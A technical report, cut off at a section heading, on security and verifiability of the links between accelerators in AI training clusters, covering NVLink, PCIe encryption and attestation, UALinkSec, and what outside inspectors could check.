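# Security and monitoring requirements for the links between accelerators in AI training clusters

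## The links in a training cluster and what it means to verify a requirement

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised chips, called accelerators, that train one model together. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which NVIDIA and AMD sell, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for its own data centres. A frontier model is far too large for one chip to train, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators, which exchange numbers at every step of training.

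The links between accelerators matter for security and regulation. A thief with access to a link could copy parts of a model, and a saboteur could alter the data in transit. Someone outside the company could learn a good deal about the size of a training run from which chips exchange data and how much. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) single out these links as a place to check and enforce safety rules because current methods cannot train frontier models without them.

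A rule-maker, a customer or a standards body might require encrypted links, proof of each device's identity, traffic measurements, and limits on link speed and on which chips may connect. Such requirements are fairly easy to write, but verifying them depends on which link they cover and who controls the equipment at each end.

### One gradient exchange, link by link

Take two racks of NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs in each, and suppose that every GPU holds its own copy of a model with 36 billion parameters. Each copy reads different training text and computes a gradient, a list with one correction per parameter. At two bytes per entry the list takes up 72 gigabytes (GB). Before any copy changes its parameters, all 144 have to combine their lists into one average. That step is the gradient exchange. (Real runs usually also split each copy over several GPUs, which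 adds traffic of its own.)

The exchange begins on the scale-up network, the fastest links, which here connect the GPUs in one rack. Each GPU handles one seventy-second of the list, a slice of 1 GB. It sends the other 71 slices to the GPUs that handle them and adds up the 72 versions of its own slice. The data travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's link technology, through switches that give every GPU a direct route to every other. According to NVIDIA's January 2026 technical description of the platform, the switches can also do part of the summing, which cuts the traffic of this step by up to half.

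NVIDIA's product page lists NVLink bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU and 216 TB/s for the rack, counting both directions. Many documents still list 3.6 and 260 TB/s. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* attributes the difference to an unannounced edit by NVIDIA in early September 2026. AMD's competing Helios rack has a nominal bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s per GPU, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

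Next the sums cross to the other rack over the scale-out network. Each GPU passes its 1 GB slice to a network card, a ConnectX-9 in NVIDIA's system, which splits it into packets and sends them to the GPU with the matching slice in the second rack. The cards give each GPU 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction. Ethernet or InfiniBand switches connect the cards. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch chip, Spectrum-6, handles 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 64 GPUs at full rate, so a large cluster needs many of them in layers. After the slices from both racks are added, every GPU sends its finished slice to the 71 others in its rack, again over NVLink, and all 144 copies then hold the same average.

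The network inside each rack carries far more of the exchange than the network between racks. Assuming the links run at full speed, with no overhead and no help from the switches, each GPU sends 142 GB within its rack in about 95 milliseconds and 1 GB to the other rack in 5 milliseconds. In total, roughly 10 TB moves within each rack and 72 GB leaves it. A cap on traffic between racks therefore restricts only a small part of the exchange, but training across racks cannot work without that part.

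"Bandwidth per GPU" needs a definition because network engineers count bits in one direction, while NVIDIA's product page lists bytes in both directions combined. By the second measure, 1.6 Tb/s is 0.4 TB/s, but the page now lists 0.45 TB/s. TechRadar noticed the 12.5% increase and found no explanation from NVIDIA. One guess is that NVIDIA began to count the separate 800 Gb/s infrastructure processor in each tray of four GPUs, since each GPU's share of that bandwidth would be exactly the extra 0.05 TB/s. Anyone drafting a legal limit on "scale-out bandwidth" would have to specify whether such a port counts.

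The numbers also go out of date quickly. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists the previous generation at 1.8 TB/s per GPU within a rack and 800 Gb/s between racks. In 2020, NVIDIA's A100 had 0.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, a fifth of today's figure.

### Copper, fibre and the size of a pod

nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that copper is cheap and fast over the three to five metres within a rack, but longer high-speed links need optical fibre. In the NVL72, the GPUs are connected by what NVIDIA calls a copper spine. One rack contains about 5,000 cables, with two miles of copper in total, according to the reference site glennklockwood. The Spectrum-6 switches convert electrical signals to light inside the switch package, and fibre carries the light from there.

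Some scale-up networks use fibre as well as copper. Google's TPU v4 connected 4,096 chips in a single scale-up network, with copper within racks and fibre between them (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes how the newer TPU 8i, which Google built more for running models than for training them, uses copper to connect the boards in a group and optical switches to connect the groups. The medium matters to an inspector because a simple splitter can copy the light in a fibre, while copying a copper signal requires active electronics on the line.

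The term "pod" is just as imprecise. It means a group of accelerators joined into one unit by high-bandwidth links, but NVIDIA's SuperPOD has 576 GPUs, its Vera Rubin POD has 1,152, and a pod of Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, has 9,600. A rule that limits traffic "between pods" would not apply to a Google customer training on all 9,600 chips in one pod. Beyond the pod, Google's separate scale-out network, Virgo, can link more than 134,000 of these chips.

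| Link | Current example | Bandwidth | Usual medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to its two GPUs | NVLink-C2C | 1.8 TB/s per processor, both directions | Electrical, on the module |
| GPU to host and other devices | PCI Express, sixth generation | 0.256 TB/s per GPU, both directions | Electrical, within the tray |
| Scale-up network | NVLink 6 | 3 TB/s per GPU, both directions | Copper in NVIDIA's racks; copper and fibre in Google's pods |
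| Scale-out network | ConnectX-9 cards with Ethernet or InfiniBand | 0.45 TB/s per GPU, both directions | Fibre between racks |
| Front end | Data-centre uplinks | Under 1 Gb/s for 256 older GPUs serving users (estimate) | Fibre |

### Storage and the outside world

A training run also reads its data from storage and periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model's parameters. Many data centres carry this traffic on its own network, while others let it share switches with management traffic. Storage traffic stays inside the building, so it is back-end traffic, like the gradient exchange. Vendors classify it differently. Google's TPU 8t racks, for example, reach storage through a network called Jupiter, which Gupta and Mugazambi label "north-south", the usual name for front-end traffic.

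Front-end traffic proper runs between the data centre and the outside world. It includes users' questions, the model's answers and the staff's remote access. The volume is small. nacicankaya estimates it for a unit of 256 H100-generation GPUs by scaling serving figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such a unit would produce some 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At 250 bytes each, mostly overhead, that comes to 0.77 Gb/s. One Rubin GPU's network cards can send about two thousand times as much. The comparison mixes chip generations, and the estimate covers only answering users, but the gap is so wide that correcting for both would not close it.

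An outsider who monitors the building's uplinks handles little data and sees what goes in and out, but doesn't see the gradient exchange, which never crosses those links.

### Encryption, identity, attestation and telemetry

Link encryption in data centres generally takes the form of authenticated encryption, which hides data and exposes any alteration. A common scheme is AES-GCM; O'Gara and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 already had dedicated circuits for it on its PCI Express connection. The two ends of a link share a secret key *K*. The sender gives each packet a number *n*, normally from a counter, and computes from *K* and *n* a stream of random-looking bits, *S*(*K*, *n*). It combines the stream with the message *P* bit by bit, an operation written ⊕:

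*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *n*)

The receiver computes the same stream and applies it again to get *P* back. Anyone without the key sees only *C*.

The sender also computes a check value, typically 128 bits long, from the key, the counter, the encrypted message and the packet's header. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the results differ. An attacker who flips one bit of a gradient cannot produce the matching check value without the key.

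The counter prevents the sender from reusing the same stream and lets the receiver detect replayed packets. If a sender used the same *n* twice under one key, an eavesdropper could XOR the two packets to cancel the stream and obtain *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂. An attacker could also record a valid packet and resend it unchanged, adding an old gradient to a new sum. The packet's check value would still be correct, so the receiver must also remember which counters it has seen and reject repeats.

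Even when traffic is encrypted, switches need to read addresses, so an observer can usually still see which devices communicate, when, and how much they send. A switch that adds up gradients must also read the gradients, so the encryption has to end at that switch, and everyone then has to trust it as well.

Encryption doesn't protect data sent to an impostor, so devices also need certificates to verify each other's identity. During manufacture, a chip receives or generates a private key that should never leave it. The maker signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip. When two devices connect, each sends the other a fresh random number to sign, checks the signature against the certificate, and checks the certificate against the maker's public key. They agree on a key for encrypting the traffic only after these checks pass.

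Attestation uses the same machinery to report what a device is running. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security module on the device that holds the private key, collects measurements such as a fingerprint of the loaded firmware, and signs them. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A fresh random number in the request prevents the device's owner from reusing an old report. The result is only as reliable as the module's protection against tampering, and it covers only what the module measures. For example, an accurate report on a card's firmware might not reveal a second cable that someone has run to the next rack.

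Telemetry consists of the measurements that devices continually report about themselves, such as bytes sent, errors and whether a link is up. Operators collect it to find faults, and NVIDIA's NVLink switches stream it for each link. Ordinary telemetry is unsigned or passes through software that the operator controls. This is not a problem for the operator, but an outsider would have to trust the operator unless the device itself signed the measurements.

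### Three purposes that need different evidence

An operator wants to keep out thieves and saboteurs. It owns the equipment, partly trusts its own administrators, and can read every setting.

Customers who rent parts of the same cluster want to prevent other tenants from reading their traffic or slowing it down. NVIDIA's network cards and infrastructure processors enforce this separation outside the tenant's own software. A customer may also want protection from the operator, which requires a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

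Proving a claim about a cluster to an outsider is harder, because the party making the claim (the prover) owns the hardware and may have reason to lie to the party checking it (the verifier). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the verifier's task into checking that the declared uses are what the prover says they are and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Ordinary security products do neither, because they are designed to protect the hardware's owner.

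Link encryption can improve security while making monitoring harder. Suppose a company has promised to use a certain hall only to serve finished models and never to train new ones. It encrypts all traffic between racks and keeps the keys. A thief who taps a fibre can't read the traffic, but neither can an inspector who taps it with permission, so the inspector can't tell a gradient from a user's half-finished answer. Anyone who holds the shared key can also compute valid check values for packets that no accelerator ever sent, so the company could fabricate an entire log of encrypted traffic. The inspector can rely only on the volume and timing of the traffic, which do differ between training and serving.

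Other arrangements for the keys would change this. nacicankaya suggests that after each session the prover release its old keys to a secured cluster that checks the verifier's own recordings. That fails where the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, so the strongest protection for a customer can also make inspection hardest. O'Gara and colleagues raise a more forceful option, in which whoever issues the keys uses them to limit how many chips can talk to each other, so that the same circuits enforce a rule against their owner. An outsider seems to learn almost nothing from being told that the links are encrypted without also being told who holds the keys.

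### Where a control sits, and how to check it

A physical-layer control limits the wiring or the signal, such as how many links a chip has, how fast they run, or whether any cable leaves the pod. NVIDIA's recent speed cut shows the effect, although it wasn't intended as a control. Hardwareluxx reports that NVIDIA lowered the NVLink signal from 56 gigahertz to 47 because it could not keep the signal clean at the higher frequency, and bandwidth fell almost in proportion. Software on the cluster cannot send more data than the signal carries, but if the lower speed is only a setting, anyone who can change the setting can lift the limit.

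Protocol-level controls are rules that the devices at the two ends of a link apply to each other's messages, either in their circuits or in manufacturer-signed firmware. Examples include encrypting messages and refusing to bring up the link until the other device has shown a valid certificate.

Software-level controls are built into programs that the operator installs and can replace, such as drivers, job schedulers and cluster management tools. O'Gara and colleagues describe a trade-off with no simple solution. Management software has the most complete information about how the whole cluster is connected, but its owner can easily alter it. A network card or switch is harder to alter but has information only about the devices directly attached to it. Enforcing a limit such as "no more than 10,000 connected chips" requires both information about the whole cluster and resistance to tampering.

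Checking also takes different forms, which people often confuse. A conformance test examines a sample product in a laboratory and shows that the design can meet a specification, but not that anyone has switched the feature on. A specification sheet is weaker evidence still; TechRadar found one NVIDIA page whose per-GPU figures no longer added up to the system totals beside them. Attestation of an installed device shows that a particular card, identified by its serial number, is running approved firmware with encryption enabled at that time. A site inspection can find things that no device reports, such as an undeclared rack or an extra bundle of fibre, but the inspector cannot see what firmware is running, and the findings start to go out of date when the inspector leaves. Accelerators in large clusters constantly fail and need replacing, so even an honest operator's inventory is soon out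 of date. None of these checks would reveal a second data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

### Five questions for any requirement

Five questions help establish how much of a requirement such as "encrypt all traffic between racks" anyone could check. They work equally well for an export rule or a hardware proposal.

1. What exactly is required? The sentence leaves open whether storage traffic counts, whether a switch may decrypt, and who holds the keys. A speed limit would have to name its ports, its units and its direction.

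2. Where is it enforced? If the network card encrypts by default and refuses unencrypted connections, the control is at protocol level. If an administrator's script turns encryption on, it is at software level, and another script can turn it off.

3. Who can check it? The operator can read the settings. A customer can ask for an attestation, provided the operator passes it on. An outside inspector also has to trust the chip maker, whose certificates stand behind every signature, and between rival states that trust may be missing.

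4. What evidence results? It may be a laboratory report on a product, a device's signed statement, a traffic record or an inspector's notes. These differ in how easily the prover could forge them and in how long they stay true.

5. What does it cost, and what does it miss? Costs include money, speed and exposure of secrets; for network taps, nacicankaya sets a ceiling of 5% of the value of the monitored computing equipment and would prefer less than 1%. As for gaps, this demand leaves NVLink inside the rack untouched. Limits on direct links between chips have a gap of their own, because data can take a detour over PCI Express through the host processor, more slowly. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. In the example of the two racks, those averages came to 72 GB out of some 10 TB.

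## PCI Express: authenticated devices and encrypted links

PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection inside a server. It connects the processor to network cards, storage drives and, in most servers with Intel or AMD processors, accelerators. In the two-rack example, each GPU's 1 GB slice of gradients crosses PCIe on its way to the network card. PCI-SIG, an association of hardware companies, maintains the standard. It and other industry bodies have published ways to prove a device's identity, encrypt the link and admit a device into a protected environment.

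The demand for device authentication and link encryption came from confidential computing. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, early trusted execution environments protected only the processor and system memory. With large language models, much of the work then moved to GPUs, which those environments did not protect. A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine, whose memory even the cloud operator cannot read, now needs the protection to cover the PCIe link and the GPU as well.

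### SPDM: from certificate to session key

Before the processor encrypts anything, it has to authenticate the device at the other end of the link. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), from the industry association DMTF, defines how. For a GPU in confidential mode, the driver inside the virtual machine sends the requests, as the "requester", and the GPU's own firmware answers them, as the "responder". Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) show one route for the messages, a mailbox in the PCIe device's configuration space.

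The two sides first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms that both support. The responder then sends a chain of certificates. A trusted authority issues the first, each certificate contains the key needed to check the signature on the next, and the last contains the device's public key. In one variant, the device adds its own certificate, whose key it derives partly from a hash of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key.

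The requester then sends its challenge, a fresh random number. The responder computes a hash *H* (a short fingerprint) of the transcript *T*, the record of the messages exchanged so far, and signs it with its private key *sk*:

*σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*T*))

The requester checks *σ* with the public key from the certificate. *T* includes the earlier negotiation as well as the random number, so the check fails if an attacker has tricked the two sides into using a weaker algorithm.

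Next the requester can ask for the measurements that attestation relies on, usually hashes of the firmware and settings. Signing them is optional under SPDM.

The last step produces a session key. In the Diffie–Hellman method, the requester picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, and the responder picks *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. Both can compute *g*ᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper who sees only *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ cannot feasibly do so. The responder signs its part of the exchange so that an attacker between the two cannot impersonate it. The host can optionally prove its identity to the device in the same way. DMTF also offers a newer scheme, ML-KEM, designed to withstand quantum computers.

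Most of SPDM is optional. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for security firmware, lists only four mandatory commands: three for the opening negotiation and one for asking again when a device isn't ready. Certificates, challenges and measurements are optional under DMTF's rules, though OpenPRoT makes them compulsory for its own devices. NVIDIA's attestation guide (2025) lists these three functions but no command for exchanging a session key. A device with only those functions could prove what it is running but couldn't set up an encrypted SPDM session. A requirement to "support SPDM" would therefore guarantee very little unless it named the commands. It can now cite SPDM as an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

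DMTF leaves key generation to manufacturers. It strongly recommends a unique, randomly generated key for each device, but outsiders must rely on the factory to tell them whether it kept copies.

### Who acts on the result

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) states that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestation results where nobody looks. The verifier needs to be able to withhold some privilege, such as a decryption key or network access.

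NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an arrangement in which NVIDIA's attestation service checks signed reports from the GPU and the processor against known-good values, and only then does the customer release the key that decrypts the model. The manufacturer thus supplies the device's identity and also runs the service that checks its report. Part of the enforcement is in software. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August release notes that the driver rejects work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set, either by the attestation software or manually by the user.

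Operators also have reason to avoid false alarms. Trusted Computing Group notes that a supercomputer with thousands of TPUs needs nearly all its parts at once, and that one wrong attestation failure could lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions. A stronger adversary, such as a government, could force a cloud provider to install altered software. A customer would then learn nothing from a matching fingerprint unless an auditor had examined the software behind it or the provider had published it.

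The Linux Plumbers slides assign attestation to the operating system on a training cluster that runs without virtual machines. The operator controls that operating system, so an outsider would need another way to send the attestation challenge and receive the signed reply unaltered.

### Encrypting the link and admitting the device

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects packets on the link. The two ports encrypt and check them in hardware with AES-GCM, using keys that the host sets up through an SPDM session. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), IDE sits between the layer that forms read and write requests and the layer that delivers them reliably. Programs can use IDE without changes, but they may not detect a failure in it. PCI-SIG introduced IDE with version 6.0 of the standard,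 but some version 5.0 hardware also supports it.

An encrypted link doesn't settle whether a device should have access to a virtual machine's private memory. That is the job of the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), where TEE stands for trusted execution environment. Intel (2023) arranges its version in the order SPDM, IDE, assignment. In outline:

1. A security module on the host, outside the operator's control software, authenticates the device with SPDM and collects its certificates and measurements.
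2. The module sets up IDE keys at both ends of the link.
3. It orders the device to lock its configuration. If the operator's software later changes a locked setting, the device drops into an error state and loses its access.
4. The virtual machine examines the certificates, the measurements and a report of the locked settings, and accepts or refuses the device.
5. If the virtual machine accepts, the device starts, and the processor lets it read and write the private memory directly.

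This is a protocol-level control that leaves the decision to the customer. It protects a tenant against an operator who controls all the ordinary software on the machine, but does much less against an owner with laboratory tools. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe bus, as threats the system covers, and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". A tenant of a reputable cloud can perhaps accept that exclusion, but it leaves out one of the main threats for a verifier who suspects the owner of the building. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements partly address this by letting a remote party establish who physically controls a machine.

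### From bounce buffers to inline encryption

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. These GPUs cannot read a virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that anyone on the machine can read. The driver encrypts the data before placing it in the buffer. The GPU then copies it across PCIe, checks it and decrypts it in its own memory. Results return the same way. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), these transfers and a longer delay each time the processor launches a program on the GPU are the main sources of overhead in the H100's confidential mode.

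With inline encryption, the PCIe ports encrypt packets in transit using IDE, and TDISP lets the GPU read private memory directly, which removes the extra copying. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the processor and the GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and that any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted packets through. For NVIDIA GPUs, that means the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. For processors, Intel names its Xeon 6 line, whose version of the feature is called TDX Connect.

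The move from bounce buffers to inline encryption has been slow. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe inline encryption on Blackwell as an available alternative in one passage of their August 2025 paper and as something for "the future" in another. NVIDIA's release notes of the same month list only bounce-buffer modes for Blackwell. Intel had expected operating-system support late in 2025, but its description of the newer DGX Rubin NVL8, a system with eight NVIDIA GPUs and Xeon 6 processors, still lists an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer" for the path between processor and GPU. In September 2026, the software interface for TDX Connect was still a draft open to comment. Some cloud provider may already run the inline version, but a buyer shouldn't infer this from the chip's name. A rule that "traffic between processor and GPU must be encrypted" wouldn't determine which method is used, because both satisfy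 it.

The older method has limits that matter in a training cluster. NVIDIA's notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode, so gradients bound for another rack would have to pass through the host's memory. According to the notes, Blackwell's confidential mode also could not yet change its encryption keys during operation. On the H100, each channel has a fixed supply of counter values, and transfers fail once they run out under one key. A customer who cannot change the key has to restart the virtual machine. Being unable to change keys during operation would have been an obstacle to any requirement on the lifetime of keys.

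Confidential mode also reduces telemetry. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, and restricts the server's management controller to anonymous health data. An inspector might want to use the counters for the same purpose, but would lose access to them as well as to readable traffic.

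### What it costs

The two most recent sets of measurements come from companies with an interest in the result. One is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai, who ran the same jobs twice on one server with B200 GPUs and Intel processors, changing only the confidential settings. A well-configured system answered users 1–3% more slowly in confidential mode. Standard serving software lost 30–40% of its performance, which they attribute to avoidable settings. They found no effect on the GPU's arithmetic, energy use or usable memory.

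In their account, the overhead has two parts. Each operation that the processor starts on the GPU has a fixed delay, which matters less when the GPU handles many requests together. Encrypting traffic between GPUs over NVLink adds overhead that grows with the share of time spent on that traffic. Training spends much of its time on such exchanges, so overhead measured while a model answers users can't be applied to a training run.

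NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on its B300 GPUs and advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests in its table reached that level. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. With short prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, although a fixed delay per operation should matter less as the load grows. Traffic between the GPUs may explain the rise, but NVIDIA gives no breakdown.

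A loss of a few percent is a weak reason to reject an encryption requirement. The 30–40% figure matters more for the wording of a rule, because an operator seeking an exemption could truthfully report that figure from a badly configured system.

### Retimers and switches

A PCIe link often runs through other chips. A retimer receives a weakened signal, reconstructs the bits and sends them on at full strength. A switch directs packets among several devices. Both run firmware and are easy to leave out of an inventory of devices that handle data.

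The harm a compromised retimer or switch could do depends on how the link is encrypted. On an unencrypted link, it has access to all the traffic. nacicankaya considers retimers as places to copy traffic for inspection, since they hold the clean digital signal. If IDE runs from end to end, a retimer or switch can't read the data, but it can still drop packets, slow the link or shut it down. If the encryption ends at a switch and restarts on the other side, the switch handles the data unencrypted, so its firmware has to be as trustworthy as the GPU's.

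The remedy is secure boot, in which permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the firmware before running it. *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*, written by Chhodavdia for Astera Labs, which sells retimers and switches, argues that these parts need secure boot because they add up to a large risk: a rack contains many of them, and staff replace them often. Astera Labs has a commercial interest in this argument and offers no incident data, but the reasoning seems sound, and the accompanying checklist could serve as a draft requirement.

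Under that checklist, the first check has to rest on something an attacker can't change, such as a key fingerprint burned into the chip. Signatures should cover configuration files and recovery images as well as the main firmware, because an altered configuration file can do damage even when the firmware is intact. When a check fails, the device should report the fault and not silently fall back to unsigned code. The owner also needs a way to revoke a compromised signing key and to block old, faulty versions. A block that is too strict can prevent operators from returning to a safe version after a bad update.

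Chhodavdia leaves open who should hold the signing key. The customer depends on the vendor's security if the vendor holds it, but a customer that holds the key can approve any firmware it likes, which is useful for an operator and a problem for an inspector. A third option is to require signatures from both. The mechanism would also allow an inspector to hold the second key, though Chhodavdia doesn't propose this and the inspector would then have to approve every urgent repair. Chhodavdia recommends adding attestation to secure boot for switches, which have larger firmware. A verifier would want attestation in any case, because secure boot alone produces no evidence for anyone outside the machine.

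### What the compliance programme tests

PCI-SIG runs workshops where companies test their products against the standard and with other makers' equipment. The tests against the standard cover the electrical signal, the configuration registers and the behaviour of the link and its packets. PCI-SIG can add a product that passes to its Integrators List. The programme exists mainly so that a card from one company works in a server from another. The tests do not cover how a retimer checks its own firmware or whether a manufacturer protects its keys.

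IDE is an optional feature, so a product can comply with PCIe without encrypting anything. CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advises makers of hardware with IDE to adopt "updated test procedures" so that their products comply with the corrected standard. It is unclear from the notice whether a product with IDE must pass those tests before PCI-SIG will list it. Buyers who want assurance that a product has passed should ask specifically for its IDE test results. Even with those results, only an attestation could confirm the settings of an installed device.

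### A fault in the standard itself

On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG and the CERT Coordination Center disclosed three flaws in IDE. Four Intel employees had found them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaws were in the specification itself, so a chip that followed it correctly could still have them. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), lists the IDE specification as the affected product, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* labels the flaw "non-AMD" even though AMD's processors have it.

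The affected guarantee is integrity, particularly freshness. IDE should ensure that a receiver accepts only correct packets in a valid order, but under certain conditions the receiver could accept old or incorrect data, such as a stale gradient.

PCI-SIG issued an erratum for version 6.0 and a draft change to the rules on packet order, which it plans to include in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply the change to version 5.0 hardware. The corrections reach installed machines mostly as firmware updates, so they depend on the same signing and update process as any other firmware.

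SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* lists certain Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 chips as affected. The CERT Coordination Center began notifying companies in early September. By the day of publication, it listed Intel and AMD as affected, and NVIDIA and three others as unaffected. The status of the other 19 organisations on its list, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, was unknown.

AMD rates the first flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10, largely because an attacker needs local access and high privileges. That score is fair for a cloud customer worried about strangers, but it means less to a verifier who doubts the cluster's owner, because the owner already has that access and those privileges.

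The disclosure also changes what a verifier should accept from an attestation. A report from before the update could accurately show a genuine processor, approved firmware and IDE switched on while the link still had the flaw. The verifier therefore has to remove the old firmware from its list of good values. For most of the organisations on CERT Coordination Center's list, it could not yet have known on 9 December whether any firmware needed to be removed.

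## UALink and NVLink: protecting the links that join accelerators into one machine

PCIe encryption protects data only as far as the GPU, but most of the data in a gradient exchange moves between GPUs over the scale-up network. In the two-rack example, each GPU sent 1 GB across PCIe towards the other rack, while roughly 10 TB moved inside each rack over NVLink. The scale-up network therefore needs its own protection.

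NVIDIA designs NVLink and its switches and decides what to publish about them. Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is an open standard for the same purpose. AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced it in May 2024, and the consortium that maintains it published version 1.0 in April 2025.

### What an eavesdropper would find

These links carry more than gradients. Developers split a large model across accelerators in several ways at once, and *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains what each method sends over the network. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators split the computation of a single layer and exchange partial results many times per training step. In expert parallelism, each token travels to the accelerators that hold the parts of the model chosen for it, and the results travel back. Both methods mostly send activations,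 the intermediate values a model computes from its input, while the parameters stay in memory. Data parallelism, the method in the two-rack example, sends gradients. It also sends pieces of the parameters if the copies of the model divide the stored parameters among themselves.

A customer with confidential prompts should worry most about activations, while a developer who fears theft of the model needs to know whether its training method sends parameters across the link. Delay matters to both, because the accelerators in a tensor-parallel group often can't continue until partial results arrive. Designers of these links therefore resist anything that slows messages.

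*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a rough estimate of what encryption would cost. An H100 moves up to 900 GB per second over NVLink and performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At some 75 operations per byte, encrypting everything with AES-GCM would need

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, or a similar share of its energy or board space. This is an order-of-magnitude figure for one older chip. It suggests that dedicated circuits are affordable, but not what they would do to a training run.

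### UALinkSec: from accelerator to accelerator

UALink lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. A message passes through four layers on its way out. The protocol layer forms a request, for example to write 256 bytes at a certain address. The transaction layer packs requests and responses into 64-byte units. The data link layer combines those into 640-byte units and adds a checksum. The physical layer, which UALink takes from Ethernet with small changes, sends the bits. The message then crosses a switch and passes through the same layers in reverse at the other end.

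The UALink consortium at first left security out because it assumed higher layers would handle it. Neustadter and van der Leest write in *Securing UALink* that this changed with draft 0.7, which introduced a security feature called UALinkSec. Both work for Synopsys, which sells circuit designs for it.

In *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*, AMD's Kalyanasundharam describes the adversaries that UALinkSec should stop. One has physical access and attaches a device to the line, perhaps long before using it. On machines with confidential computing, the adversaries also include the company that runs the infrastructure and any other customers in the same pod.

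UALinkSec encrypts requests, read responses and write responses. In Kalyanasundharam's diagram, the protected path runs from one accelerator to the other across the switch, so nobody has to trust the switch with the contents. The switch still reads the destination, a 10-bit number that identifies one accelerator in the pod, so whoever controls the switch can see the pattern of traffic.

The customer's trusted execution environment configures UALinkSec. *Securing Scale-Up AI* (YanTaro C, 2026) describes a design sold by Cadence that uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Each pair of accelerators has a separate master key, from which the hardware derives the working keys. A full pod of 1,024 accelerators has 523,776 pairs, and each accelerator must keep track of 1,023 partners. In the competing Synopsys design, each chip regenerates a root key from tiny physical irregularities in its silicon, so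 it never has to store that key. A security module on the chip derives further keys from the root key and loads them into the encryption circuits.

In a rented pod, the customer rather than the operator controls the keys. A developer that trains on its own cluster is both, so it would hold the keys itself, and an outside inspector would need its cooperation to read anything.

### What "mandatory" means here

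Neustadter and van der Leest call encryption mandatory and authentication optional. Kalyanasundharam describes what UALinkSec does "when enabled", and Cadence sells it as an optional component that a system can bypass for selected traffic. These statements are consistent if encryption is mandatory only when UALinkSec is in use, and the whole feature can be left off. In that case, a link labelled UALink would not necessarily be encrypted.

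The option to skip authentication matters more than it may seem. Without its check value, AES-GCM is only the bit-by-bit combination of message and stream, *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*. Suppose an attacker on the line replaces *C* with *C* ⊕ *D*, where *D* is a pattern of the attacker's choice. The receiver removes the stream and obtains

(*C* ⊕ *D*) ⊕ *S* = *P* ⊕ *D*

Each bit the attacker flips in the encrypted message also flips in the decrypted message. If *D* has a single 1, at the position of a gradient entry's sign bit, an entry of 0.01 becomes −0.01. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original value to do this, and needs to know the packet's layout only to target a particular entry rather than corrupt data at random.

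The link's ordinary checksum does not prevent this. It is designed to catch accidental errors and uses no secret, so a device on the line can alter a message and compute a matching checksum. Only the optional part of UALinkSec, which also covers replayed messages, would expose the change. Requiring encryption on scale-up links may be enough for a rule against theft, but a rule against sabotage would also have to explicitly require authentication and replay protection.

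### Virtual pods

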